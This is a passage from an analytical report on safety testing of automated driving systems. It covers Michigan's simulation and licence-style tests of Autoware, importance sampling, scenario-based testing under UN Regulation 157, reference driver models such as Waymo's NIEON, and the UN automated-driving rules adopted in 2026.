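The group bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the exact position of everything around it, so these crashes came from its decisions rather than from errors in perception. At a marked crossing, Autoware started braking 0.6 to 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out, and it hit no one in 150 runs. Away from a crossing, it started braking after 1.0 to 3.1 seconds, or not at all, and hit the pedestrian in most runs, including 21 of the 27 low-risk ones. There was no collision in 21 runs, but in 15 of those Autoware had driven past before the pedestrian reached its path.

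The test staged one situation with a person at a crossing and another with a person elsewhere, and Autoware stopped only at the crossing. A driving examiner who saw a learner stop for someone at a crossing would assume that the learner would also stop for someone elsewhere.

The percentages are easy to misread, though. In 2026 Autoware avoided a crash in 44 of the 153 runs with an oncoming car, but it didn't steer out of the way in any of them. In 20 of the 44, the two cars happened to pass with almost no gap, and in the other 24 the run ended before they met.

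### Why four verdicts changed

Autoware's score was the same in both versions, but four verdicts were different. It went from failing to passing when another car cut in or drifted over from the next lane, and from passing to failing when it turned left across traffic or joined a roundabout. Neither version explains the changes.

The differences between Autoware's 2025 and 2026 results were not just luck. Both versions of the test had 40 cases of joining a roundabout. Autoware passed all of them in 2025 but crashed in four in 2026, including one where it crashed in all three runs. When another car turned right in front of it, Autoware failed 39 of 72 cases in 2025 and only 3 of 72 in 2026. The cases, the simulator or Autoware itself must have changed between the versions. The list of cases certainly changed for four situations. It became shorter for the two in which a car enters Autoware's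 lane from the side, and much longer for the two kinds of left turn.

The run-by-run data from 2026 help to explain the cut-in and left-turn results. In the cut-in runs, Autoware always braked at about 2 m/s², whatever the situation required. By the group's own calculation, only two of the 108 runs needed harder braking. Yet at least 70 runs came from cases graded medium or high risk, which should have needed about 2 m/s² or more. It is unclear why they needed so much less braking than their grades implied. The pass therefore shows that Autoware can handle cut-ins that need only gentle braking, but it provides very little evidence about harder ones.

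In the left turns, Autoware crashed in 7 of 273 runs. In all seven, it braked from the start, at an average of 1.9 to 2.7 m/s², but it needed 2.1 to 9.4 m/s² to avoid the crash. At this crash rate, the 159 runs of the 2025 version would have produced about four crashes on average, and the chance of no crashes would have been only a few per cent. The longer list of cases in 2026 probably included harder ones. Avoiding at least one of the crashes would have taken more than the 7.06 m/s² of braking that the group considers possible, although the group had tried to exclude such cases. The tester does not control how the ADS approaches, so a run can turn out harder or easier than planned.

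Autoware seems to have had the same weakness in both situations, braking too gently. It passed when the runs needed little braking and failed when some needed more. A pass or fail therefore applies only to one version of the software, one list of cases and one simulator. To compare two companies' cars, or one car before and after an update, a regulator would have to use the same simulator and equally difficult cases.

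This didn't affect the overall verdict on Autoware, which was so far from passing that any reasonable list of cases would have failed it. It would matter for a much better ADS. The 2025 version has 723 cases with three runs each, or 2,169 runs. An ADS that crashes in one run out of 1,000 would complete them all without a crash about 11% of the time. With half as many cases, it would pass 34% of the time.

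Running each case three times helps only a little. The seven left-turn crashes came from five cases, none of which ended in a crash all three times. If an ADS has a one-in-three chance of crashing in a case, it will still pass all three runs about 30% of the time.

### How much a clean pass would prove

No finite list can include every possible cut-in. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that an ADS that passes one case would probably also pass similar ones. The riskier the case, the more similar the others have to be. If the passed cases and those similar to them cover enough of the range, the researchers certify that the ADS has the skill, with a stated level of confidence. For the trials, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero.

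Autoware's results contradict this assumption. One case, in which another car turned right in front of it, was run three times. In one run, the two cars were 1.25 seconds from colliding at the start, and Autoware did not brake and crashed. In the other two, they were 1.26 and 1.28 seconds from colliding, and it braked and avoided the crash. Because the outcome can change between runs that differ by a hundredth of a second, a pass in one case is weak evidence about neighbouring cases.

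A more cautious approach is to treat the cases as random draws from the range and apply the rule of three. If an ADS passed all 723 cases in the 2025 version, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3/723, or one case in 241. Running each case three times does not triple the evidence, because the runs are so alike. The limit is much higher for a single situation. The test has only 33 cases of a pedestrian stepping into the road away from a crossing, so an ADS that passed them all might still hit the pedestrian in one such case out of 11.

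These limits apply to each dangerous situation, so converting them to crashes per mile requires knowing how often a car gets into such situations. In the Michigan crash records that the group uses, human drivers have one crash per 333,000 miles. An ADS that crashed in one out of 241 dangerous situations would match that rate only if it met such a situation no more than once in about 1,400 miles. City drivers surely meet them much more often, since the low-risk cases need only ordinary braking. Even a perfect score on this test would therefore not show that an ADS crashes as rarely as people do.

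The test also counts only collisions as failures, whereas a British examiner can fail a candidate who hits nothing. Autoware passed the traffic-light situation although all 98 of its stops ended past the stop line, by up to 1.6 metres. It passed the situation with a stopped car although it cleared the car by as little as 24 centimetres. When following another car, it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind, while driving manuals recommend 3. The 2026 version rates how cautious the ADS was in each run, from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative", but these ratings do not affect the verdict.

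On the other hand, any collision counts as a failure, whoever caused it. In 34 of the 36 crashes when Autoware turned right, it had stopped by the end of the run, and the other car, which never reacts, was still approaching. A human driving the other car might well have braked or steered around Autoware. In 63 of the 165 crashes with a car turning left in front of Autoware, that car began to turn when Autoware was at most 1.3 metres from the crossing point. Braking could not have prevented those crashes, though accelerating might have.

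### Ten cases for a Tesla

The group also tried the licence-style test on a real car, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software. The testers mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms, which a car can drive over without damage. They attached a GPS unit to the Tesla so that the platforms would start moving at the right moment, but they sent the car no information. Unlike Autoware in simulation, the Tesla had to detect the dummies with its own sensors.

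It drove at 20 mph through five cases in which another car turned left in front of it and five in which a child stepped into the road away from a crossing. The cases included at least one of each risk level, and it passed all ten. Autoware had failed in both situations, but in a simulator and at about half the speed, so the results are not directly comparable.

The Tesla trial shows, as Liu and colleagues say, that outsiders can test a commercial car without its maker's help, but it is much weaker evidence about the Tesla itself. A system that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time, and the trial left out 12 of the 14 situations. The same ten cases appear in the 2026 version, so they provide no evidence about later Tesla software.

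### Simulated drivers who make mistakes

The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how many times an ADS would crash per mile. The ADS drives laps of a computer model of Mcity, a mock town in Michigan with six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Each lap has different random traffic and ends when the ADS finishes it or crashes.

The estimate is useful only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones, and real drivers occasionally crash. Drivers in the standard computer models never crash, because traffic engineers built those models to study the flow of traffic. The group therefore gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking something for a while, such as a nearby car, a red light or a sign. It then adjusted these chances and reran the simulation until the simulated crashes matched Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per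 million miles, compared with 3.00 for the real ones. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to the real one.

Liu and colleagues tuned the simulation to produce the match, so the match is weaker evidence of realism than they claim. They could check the simulation better by predicting crash figures they had not used for tuning, such as another city's. Simulated drivers could also crash as often as real ones but for different reasons. Tests of an ADS depend most on what other drivers do in the last few seconds before a crash, including how they react to a machine that may brake unexpectedly.

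### Importance sampling

Realistic traffic is also mostly uneventful. A tester needs about 96 crashes to estimate a crash rate to within 20%, by the same calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths. An ADS as safe as Michigan's drivers would have to drive 32 million simulated miles to have that many crashes.

The group uses importance sampling to shorten this. The tester makes dangerous events happen more often than they naturally would, and then counts each crash as less than a whole one to compensate. After n laps, the estimate is

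crash rate per lap ≈ (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / n

where c is 1 if the lap ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. The weight w is the probability of that lap's traffic in natural driving, divided by its probability in the altered simulation. A lap includes a great many small decisions by other drivers, and w is the product of the ratios for all of them. Wherever the tester has left a driver's behaviour alone, the ratio is 1.

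Suppose another driver runs a red light in one lap in 10,000, and the ADS crashes in half of those laps. Its true crash rate is one in 20,000 laps, so a tester who ran 1,000 ordinary laps would probably see no crashes. The tester then alters the simulation so that a driver runs the light in one lap in 10. In 1,000 laps there will be about 100 red-light runners and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/10, or 0.001, so together they count as 0.05 crashes. Dividing by 1,000 laps gives one in 20,000, the true rate. Without the alteration, the tester would have needed a million laps to see 50 crashes.

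The method works well only if the tester has made the right events more common. Suppose the ADS also crashes in one lap where nobody runs the light. That lap has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, so this crash counts as much as about 1,100 of the others and makes the estimate more than 20 times higher. If such crashes are possible but none occurs during the test, the estimate will be too low. The formula is correct on average over many repetitions, but a regulator would see only one set of laps.

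The group's software chooses the events automatically. At each moment, for each move a nearby car might make next, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would make that move by the probability that the move would cause a crash, then adds up the results for each car. It then alters only the car with the highest total, making its dangerous moves up to 3,000 times more likely.

The tester does not know how the ADS will react, so the software uses a model of a human driver to estimate whether a move would cause a crash. This is a weakness because an ADS may crash in situations that people find easy, and the software would not make those situations more common. Liu and colleagues recognise that the model introduces errors, and limit their effect by controlling how strongly they alter the other car's behaviour.

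### How much faster the method is

The idea of altering just one car at a time came from an earlier version of the test, described in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021). Importance sampling becomes exponentially less efficient as the number of altered quantities grows, and a long motorway drive can involve hundreds of vehicles. But crashes usually involve only a few of them, for a short time. In 2018, 91.5% of fatal injuries on US roads occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles. Feng and colleagues therefore altered one car at critical moments and left the rest of the traffic natural. On a simulated motorway, this matched the accuracy of ordinary simulation with "multiple orders of magnitude" less testing.

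In 2023 the group used machine learning to train the other cars to choose their dangerous moves. Mcity explains that the researchers removed the long stretches of driving in which everyone behaves as expected, and trained the cars only on the dangerous moments. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those speeds, the 32 million miles above would shrink to between 320 and 32,000 miles. According to the US National Science Foundation's article *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the work mainly covered moving objects and the layout of the road. The researchers could extend it to other conditions, such as weather.

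These figures show how much sooner a simulation with altered traffic reaches the same result as one with unaltered traffic. They don't show whether that result is right for real roads.

### One crash every 332 miles

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps for the Driving Intelligence Test, which took 936 hours on cloud servers. The group estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The 2026 version gives the same figure from the same number of laps, so the group apparently reran only the licence-style test.

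The human rate is probably too low for a fair comparison. It leaves out unreported crashes, while the simulation counts every collision, even those at under 5 mph. The human rate may also count each crash only once, however many cars were involved. Correcting for both might raise the human rate about fourfold, but Autoware's rate would still be about 250 times worse.

A crash rate this high barely tests importance sampling. If an ADS crashes every 332 miles, a tester could see 96 crashes in about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving. The method is meant for an ADS that crashes about as rarely as people do, or less often. Such a system would have few crashes, and perhaps strange ones, so the software would be more likely to miss the events it should make more common.

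The laps also exposed faults that nobody had thought to test for. On a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around a car that edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions. The group reported the fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. Autoware also did not slow down for aggressive drivers when it had right of way, which caused several crashes. Another time, it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its software ignored traffic lights when predicting what other cars would do.

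The crash rate does not reflect all of these faults. The group excluded laps in which Autoware got stuck, even though a car that stops for no reason on a real roundabout is a hazard to others.

### Whether the simulated rate would hold on real roads

Running more laps reduces the random error in the estimated crash rate, but not any error in the simulation itself. Liu and colleagues identify the simulated sensors and the simulated people as the two main sources of simulation error.

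The group gave Autoware the exact position of every object instead of simulating its sensors, so the 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles measure only how well it makes decisions with perfect information. The human rate includes crashes by drivers who did not look. A real car running Autoware would also misjudge or miss some objects, so it would probably crash more often. The omission could decide the result for a better ADS, because one that made excellent decisions but sometimes failed to detect cyclists could still get an excellent score. The group suggests adding software that simulates what the sensors would pick up, which would be essential for testing an ADS that goes directly from camera images to steering.

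The simulated people may be harder to get right. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that simulation can predict performance on the road only if the other drivers behave as real ones do, with the same probabilities. They took those probabilities from recorded driving around Ann Arbor, and their simulated speeds and gaps between cars were close to the real ones. Standard driving models, including the Intelligent Driver Model, produced unnatural speeds and gaps, and Feng and colleagues concluded that nobody should use such models directly to build a realistic test. Liu and colleagues still used the Intelligent Driver Model for their simulated town in 2025, with different settings and with human errors added. These additions make the crash rate realistic, but the driving between crashes may still be unrealistic.

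The group made a partial check on the real Mcity track, where a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove the same route among virtual cars. The Lincoln crashed into them in several ways that resembled the simulated crashes. In one lap, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it.

This suggests that the simulation represents the car's own steering and braking reasonably well. The laps cannot show whether the simulated traffic is realistic, because the virtual cars came from the same simulation. The group also bypassed Autoware's perception again and did not calculate a crash rate from these laps to compare with the 3.01.

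A stronger check would be to compare the simulated crash rate of an ADS with its actual rate over a long road record. Waymo's 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles would be enough for a fairly precise comparison, if the company let outsiders run its software and the simulation covered the same kinds of street. Agreement would still be evidence mainly about that ADS, since another company's might fail in ways that the simulation does not reproduce.

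Unrealistic simulated traffic matters more when the measured difference is small. It is unlikely to explain a 1,000-fold difference, so a regulator could reasonably keep Autoware off public roads based on these laps. But if an ADS appeared to crash 30% less often than people, a fairly small error in the simulated drivers could account for the whole difference.

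## How does scenario-based testing work, and can the scenarios ever be complete?

The Michigan group's licence-style test is a small example of scenario testing. Researchers and regulators in Europe and Japan have worked on larger versions for years, mainly because of the mileage problem. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2020) point out in *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* that a tester who picks the situations can skip the many miles in which nothing difficult happens.

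### From recorded traffic to exact cases

Testers begin by collecting situations from recorded traffic, crash records, the ADS's own driving logs and engineers' knowledge of which situations are hard for the system. Police records describe crashes but contain little about the seconds before them, so Waymo's researchers also use video of crashes and near-crashes from cameras in volunteers' cars (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*).

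Testers then describe each situation at three levels of detail. The scheme comes from PEGASUS, a large German research project on testing automated driving. For a cut-in, the levels might look like this (the numbers are only illustrations):

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane cuts in just ahead |
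| Logical | Quantities, each with a range | The other car is 10 to 70 km/h slower, 2 to 60 metres ahead, and moves sideways at 0.3 to 2 metres per second |
| Concrete | One exact value for each quantity | It is 20 km/h slower, 6 metres ahead, and moves sideways at 1 metre per second |

Only a concrete scenario, one with exact values, can be run as a test. Testers use traffic data to decide which ranges of values are "reasonably foreseeable", then sample exact values from within those limits. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that the limits depend partly on how much risk people will accept, so data alone cannot determine them.

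Testers run most cases in simulation, because computers can run thousands quickly and nobody gets hurt. They repeat some on a track to check the simulator, and drive on public roads to see how the car behaves in real traffic.

They also need a pass mark. ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, offers two kinds, according to Kusano and colleagues. One is a maximum rate, such as fewer than one hazardous action in a given number of hours. The other is a reference driver, a model of how a competent and careful person would react. The ADS must avoid every crash that the reference driver could avoid. With a reference driver, testers can judge a single case without knowing how often it occurs.

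### Dividing the work between the company and the assessor

To simulate thousands of cases, a tester needs the ADS's software, which companies rarely hand over. De Gelder and Op den Camp, of the Dutch research institute TNO, propose a workaround. The applicant, usually the developer, would draw up a list of tests that fits the ADS's ODD. An independent assessor would compare the list with a broad description of what that ODD should involve, and send it back if something important is missing.

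The applicant then runs most of the tests and reports each result only as fail, acceptable, fair or good. The assessor uses the real car to run any test that has no reported result, repeat any whose result looks inconsistent, and spot-check some others. The assessor then advises the authority, which makes the decision.

Small faults add up, as in the British driving test. A car whose performance in a test is only "acceptable" passes that test but loses one to three points from a starting total of, say, 100. If it loses all its points, it fails the whole assessment. A car that fails a test outright can still get a restricted approval. For instance, if it fails only in poor light, the authority could restrict it to driving between sunrise and sunset.

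Spot checks put only a rough limit on how far a company can exaggerate its results. If an assessor repeats 60 randomly chosen tests and finds no discrepancies, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the company has misreported no more than 5% of its results. On a list of 10,000 tests, up to 500 results could still be misreported. Repeating tests from the list also can't reveal tests that were left off it.

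### Which cut-ins a car must avoid

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads, with a driver ready to take over. The maximum speed it allows rose from 60 km/h (37 mph) in the original version to 130 km/h (81 mph) in the version in force since January 2023. The regulation has an exact rule for cut-ins.

The rule applies at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The tester divides the gap between the cars by the difference in their speeds, which gives the time to collision (TTC), the time until they would touch if neither changed speed. The automated car must avoid a crash if

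TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the speed difference in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in m/s², and the answer is in seconds. The formula describes a car that carries on for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard braking but within the grip of the tyres on a dry road. Multiplying the TTC by v gives the gap in metres:

| The other car is slower by | TTC limit | The automated car must avoid a crash if the gap is more than |
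|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 seconds | 1.6 metres |
| 20 km/h | 0.81 seconds | 4.5 metres |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 seconds | 8.7 metres |
| 50 km/h | 1.51 seconds | 20.9 metres |
| 70 km/h | 1.97 seconds | 38.3 metres |

Suppose an automated car is driving at 60 km/h and another car cuts in ahead of it at 40 km/h. If the gap is 6 metres, the automated car needs to brake at 3.8 m/s² after the 0.35-second delay, and the rule requires it to avoid the crash. If the gap is 4 metres, it needs to brake at 7.5 m/s², and the rule doesn't require it to avoid the crash.

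The rule has two further conditions. The other car must hold its speed, so the rule does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. The car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its tyre reaches the 30-centimetre point. A car 1.8 metres wide that starts from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has to move 1.15 metres sideways to reach that point, so the rule does not apply if it moves sideways faster than about 1.6 metres per second.

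Outside these limits the automated car may crash, but it must still try to reduce the risk, and it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it responds. The regulation also requires the car to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

The approval authority chooses the speeds and distances for the track tests. It must include cut-ins on both sides of the limit, at different sideways speeds, with the other vehicle holding its speed, speeding up and slowing down. The regulation sets no number of cut-ins, but its requirements apply to every combination of values in which the system is designed to work, so preparing for only a few is risky for a manufacturer. Another test checks that the car does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something harmless, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. Simulation may add to the track and road tests but not replace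 them.

The cut-in rule appears to be unchanged. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), from a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists four supplements from 2023 to 2025, and none of their descriptions mentions the rule. A fifth supplement, which went forward for a vote in June 2026, would exempt lane-keeping systems that an authority has approved under the new UN rules for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

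### The regulation's two model drivers

The regulation also contains two models of a competent and careful driver, as guidance on which crashes are preventable. In both models, the driver can brake but not steer.

The simpler one comes from Japan, where researchers set its values by having trained drivers brake in emergencies, according to Wang and colleagues. The modelled driver starts to notice a cut-in once the other car is 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.

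In the example above, if the other car moves sideways at 1 metre per second, the model driver starts braking about 0.4 seconds after the other car's tyre passes the 30-centimetre point. To avoid a crash, the driver needs a gap of 5.7 metres at that point. If the other car moves sideways at half that speed, the driver brakes before the tyre reaches the 30-centimetre point and needs a gap of only 1.5 metres. The formula sets the limit at 4.5 metres in both cases, so it is stricter than the model driver for the faster cut-in and more lenient for the slower one.

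The other model driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. It uses "fuzzy" logic, which scores the danger from 0 to 1 instead of classing it as present or absent. The driver first checks whether the two cars' paths could cross, then whether it would have room to stop if the other car braked hard. It normally brakes at up to 4 m/s², and at up to 6 m/s² if a crash is close.

The two models can behave very differently. In the same example, the Japanese model driver does nothing until the gap is down to 11 metres, where the TTC is 2 seconds, while the fuzzy model driver can start braking at 42 metres. If the other car is 30 metres ahead and drifts sideways at only 25 centimetres per second, the fuzzy model driver brakes at about 3.7 m/s², although the other driver may just be wandering within the lane.

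### Comparing the model drivers with people

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. They took these from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers' driving for up to three years. In each case, they kept the other car's path but replaced the volunteer's braking with a model driver's response.

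| | Japanese model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without crashing | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, and did not crash | 4 | 0 |

The Japanese model typically braked half a second later than the person. Its three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly. A person reacts faster when a car swerves in, but this model always takes 1.15 seconds to react, however urgent the situation. The fuzzy model typically braked 0.7 seconds before the person, and in five cases more than 2 seconds before. Once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

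In 14 of the 38 cut-ins, the cars would have missed each other even if nobody had braked, so the Japanese model's three crashes should be counted against the 24 that required a reaction. The sample also favours the human drivers. It includes only near-crashes, which guaranteed them a perfect record because anyone who reacted too late and crashed was left out. The study shows that the Japanese model is slower than these drivers were, but not how often competent drivers would crash in such cut-ins.

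If the reference driver reacts too slowly, regulators will excuse an ADS for crashes that ordinary people avoid. If the reference driver brakes at every wobble, regulators will require an ADS to avoid crashes that no reasonable person could have prevented. That may be a good requirement for a machine, but calling it the standard of a careful human is misleading.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with a model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict." Every real driver looks away sometimes, so NIEON is a higher standard than the average driver used in Waymo's crash comparisons.

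NIEON's reaction time depends on the situation. In real traffic it is often unclear when a driver should have started to react, for example when a car creeps out of a side street. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the solution, which is to start the clock when the first surprising evidence appears and assume that the driver reacts once enough of it has built up. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line to the reactions of people who had their eyes on the road:

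reaction time = a + b × (time the surprising evidence takes to build up)

The modelled driver therefore responds faster to a car that swerves in suddenly than to one that drifts over, a distinction the Japanese model doesn't make. Lowering the parameter *a* makes the driver respond faster and the test harder. Waymo sets *a* lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists are more easily hurt.

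Waymo then simulates the model braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best outcome. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome, so this also makes the standard stricter. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes and replaced the drivers who had to respond to someone else's mistake with NIEON, which reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. This suggests that an alert driver could have prevented much of the harm, and that NIEON is a demanding standard.

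Waymo used this test before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In every group of similar conflicts, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both total collisions and serious collisions. Testing each group separately means that good results with cars can't offset bad results with cyclists. A collision counts as serious if the predicted chance of a serious injury is at least 5% for a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, and 10% for other pedestrians and for riders.

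Waymo also checks that its cases are hard enough to be informative. It runs them with faster and slower versions of NIEON, and if the failure rates in a group don't clearly differ, it adds more cases. Unlike the Michigan group, Waymo includes perception in its simulations, using either sensor data from a test track or simulated sensor data. Before each launch, it also repeats about 70 cases with a real car on a track to confirm that the simulator predicts at least as many collisions as occur there. This check works only with dummy pedestrians and cyclists, which a car can hit safely, so it provides less assurance about crashes between cars.

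Waymo sells the rides, and it also builds the reference driver, sets its reaction time and picks the cases. It says it tightens the standard over time, but an outsider would need the model and the cases to check this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance for the 2026 UN rules would leave this choice to manufacturers and would not presume that any approach is better than another.

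Scenario tests can also define failure too narrowly. Waymo's test counts a collision only if it involves the front of its car and the car is moving. It also does not estimate the risk that a car braking hard for one vehicle will be hit by another. This gap is significant because front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes on the road. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that scenario tests centre on avoiding collisions and do not judge the driving as a whole.

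### How quickly the cases multiply

Regulation No. 157 lists 16 quantities that could matter in a cut-in, including the speeds, the gap, the width of the lane, the slope, the light and the weather. Testing only five values of each would take 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, cases, a problem engineers call "parameter explosion". At 10 seconds a case, 1,000 computers would need 48 years to run them all. A city street has many more quantities to vary, and a cut-in is only one of the situations that can occur there.

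Testers limit the number of scenarios by leaving out combinations that should make no difference. Waymo assumes that if a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it hardly matters whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. Such judgements are sensible and unavoidable, but people base them on what would matter to a driver, and software may be sensitive to something else. Autoware, for example, braked in some runs of one Michigan case but not in other, nearly identical runs.

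Restricting each quantity to a foreseeable range also excludes some real cut-ins, and the exclusions add up. Suppose the range for each of the 16 quantities includes 99% of real cut-ins, and the quantities are independent. Only 85% of cut-ins would then be within range on all 16. The other 15% would be unusual in at least one way and may well include many of the dangerous ones.

### Dangers that nobody listed

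More computers would not help with a situation that is missing from the list. Waymo found such gaps when it moved from the suburb of Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. Its list already included pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars. But recordings from the new areas showed that crowds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, and that scooters and skateboards passing close by at speed were 17 times as common in the two new areas. Its researchers added cases in which someone breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing, and a person jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

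Waymo found these gaps before it removed the safety drivers, so the process worked. But Waymo found them by observing the new streets, and would not have found them from the old list alone. A city with snow would presumably need another round of observation.

Crash records are a useful check on a list of scenarios, but they describe human drivers' mistakes and contain few examples of a car that stops for traffic cones or gets stuck on a roundabout. Waymo's collision-avoidance test does not cover such failures, because it includes only conflicts that someone else starts. The company uses other methods for sensor faults and its own software's mistakes.

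Liu and colleagues conclude that testers should cover ordinary driving as well as rare events, and that a fixed list of scenarios is not enough. They cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their simulated traffic can produce combinations that nobody wrote down, but these can arise only from the behaviour they gave the simulated drivers.

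### Estimating what is missing

One way to measure coverage is to list all the combinations of road users, manoeuvres and types of road, remove the impossible ones, and count how many of the rest have a test. Waymo does something similar, and compares the result with crash databases. Regulation No. 157 also lets authorities consider coverage, and mentions minimum thresholds without setting any. A high score means only that the tests cover most of the situations people thought to list. If the list doesn't include a person directing traffic by hand, having no test for that won't lower the score.

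New driving data can provide an independent estimate. Suppose a developer records 10,000 dangerous situations and sorts them into types, and 50 of the types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next situation will be of a new type is 50 divided by 10,000, or 0.5%. If the cars meet a dangerous situation every 1,000 miles, they will meet a new type about every 200,000 miles.

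The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts situations into types. Two cut-ins may count as one type, or as two if one happened in rain. The estimate also doesn't show whether the new situation will be harmless or deadly.

Recording real driving to find unlisted dangers also brings back the mileage problem. By the rule of three, a developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that such dangers arise less than once in a million miles has to record 3 million miles without meeting one. For dangers as rare as fatal crashes, the distance is again around 275 million miles. People can drive the recording cars, which is an advantage because nobody has to trust an unproven ADS. But the recordings will not include situations that the ADS itself would create, such as another driver swerving around a robotaxi that has stopped for no reason.

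Wang and colleagues note that validation seems infeasible without an explicit rule for when to stop. A developer can stop when further driving rarely adds new cases, but the threshold for "rarely" depends on how much risk the developer decides is acceptable.

### Finding faults without estimating a crash rate

Defenders of scenario testing can accept most of this. Kusano and colleagues' test is one of several methods that together support the claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They say they do not aim to estimate a crash rate, and they do not weight the cases by how often they occur. A list of scenarios can reveal faults without being complete. If a car hits a dummy child in a case that an alert driver would handle, its developer has a fault to fix, even if the list leaves out many other cases.

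A pass is harder to interpret, because a car's crash rate depends on how often it meets each situation as well as how it copes:

crash rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ + (the same for unlisted situations)

Scenario tests provide evidence about how likely a car is to crash in the listed situations, but not about how often those situations occur or how the car handles unlisted ones. Suppose a car meets a listed danger once every 1,000 miles and crashes in one out of 1,000 of these encounters, which makes one crash per million miles. If it also meets an unlisted danger once every 100,000 miles and crashes in one out of five, that adds two crashes per million miles. Perfecting the car's behaviour in every listed situation would then remove only a third of its crashes.

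Regulation No. 157 requires the manufacturer to show that the system adds no risk compared with a manually driven car, both in each safety-relevant scenario and overall. Scenario tests can support the claim about each scenario, but the overall claim also needs evidence about how often the scenarios occur and what the list of scenarios leaves out.

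## What must a manufacturer show under the rules now in force or adopted?

Regulation No. 157 applies only to automated driving on motorways and similar roads, with a driver ready to take over. On 24 June 2026, governments adopted UN rules for every ADS from Level 3 upwards, in cars, buses and lorries. Under these rules, a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful person. The main evidence is a safety case, which the manufacturer writes and an authority or other assessor reviews.

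### Two treaties and a starting date

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, voted twice that day because its members belong to two treaties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes both votes. In one, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement, which include the EU and Japan, took part and unanimously backed UN Regulation No. 185. When one of these countries approves an automated vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China, which do not belong to that agreement, were among 13 countries that added the same requirements to a 1998 agreement as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The 1998 agreement does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

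The global technical regulation binds governments only loosely. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country should start the process of putting some or all of it into national law, and must tell the UN in writing if it decides it cannot. The law firm Covington's overview, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), calls such texts non-binding templates.

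Countries have adopted Regulation No. 185, but as of December 2026 no manufacturer can get an approval under it because it has not yet taken effect. In a legal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. That is unlikely after a unanimous vote. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* wrongly gave a date roughly one month after the vote, while an official of the responsible working party told AFP that he expected January 2027.

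### The competent and careful driver

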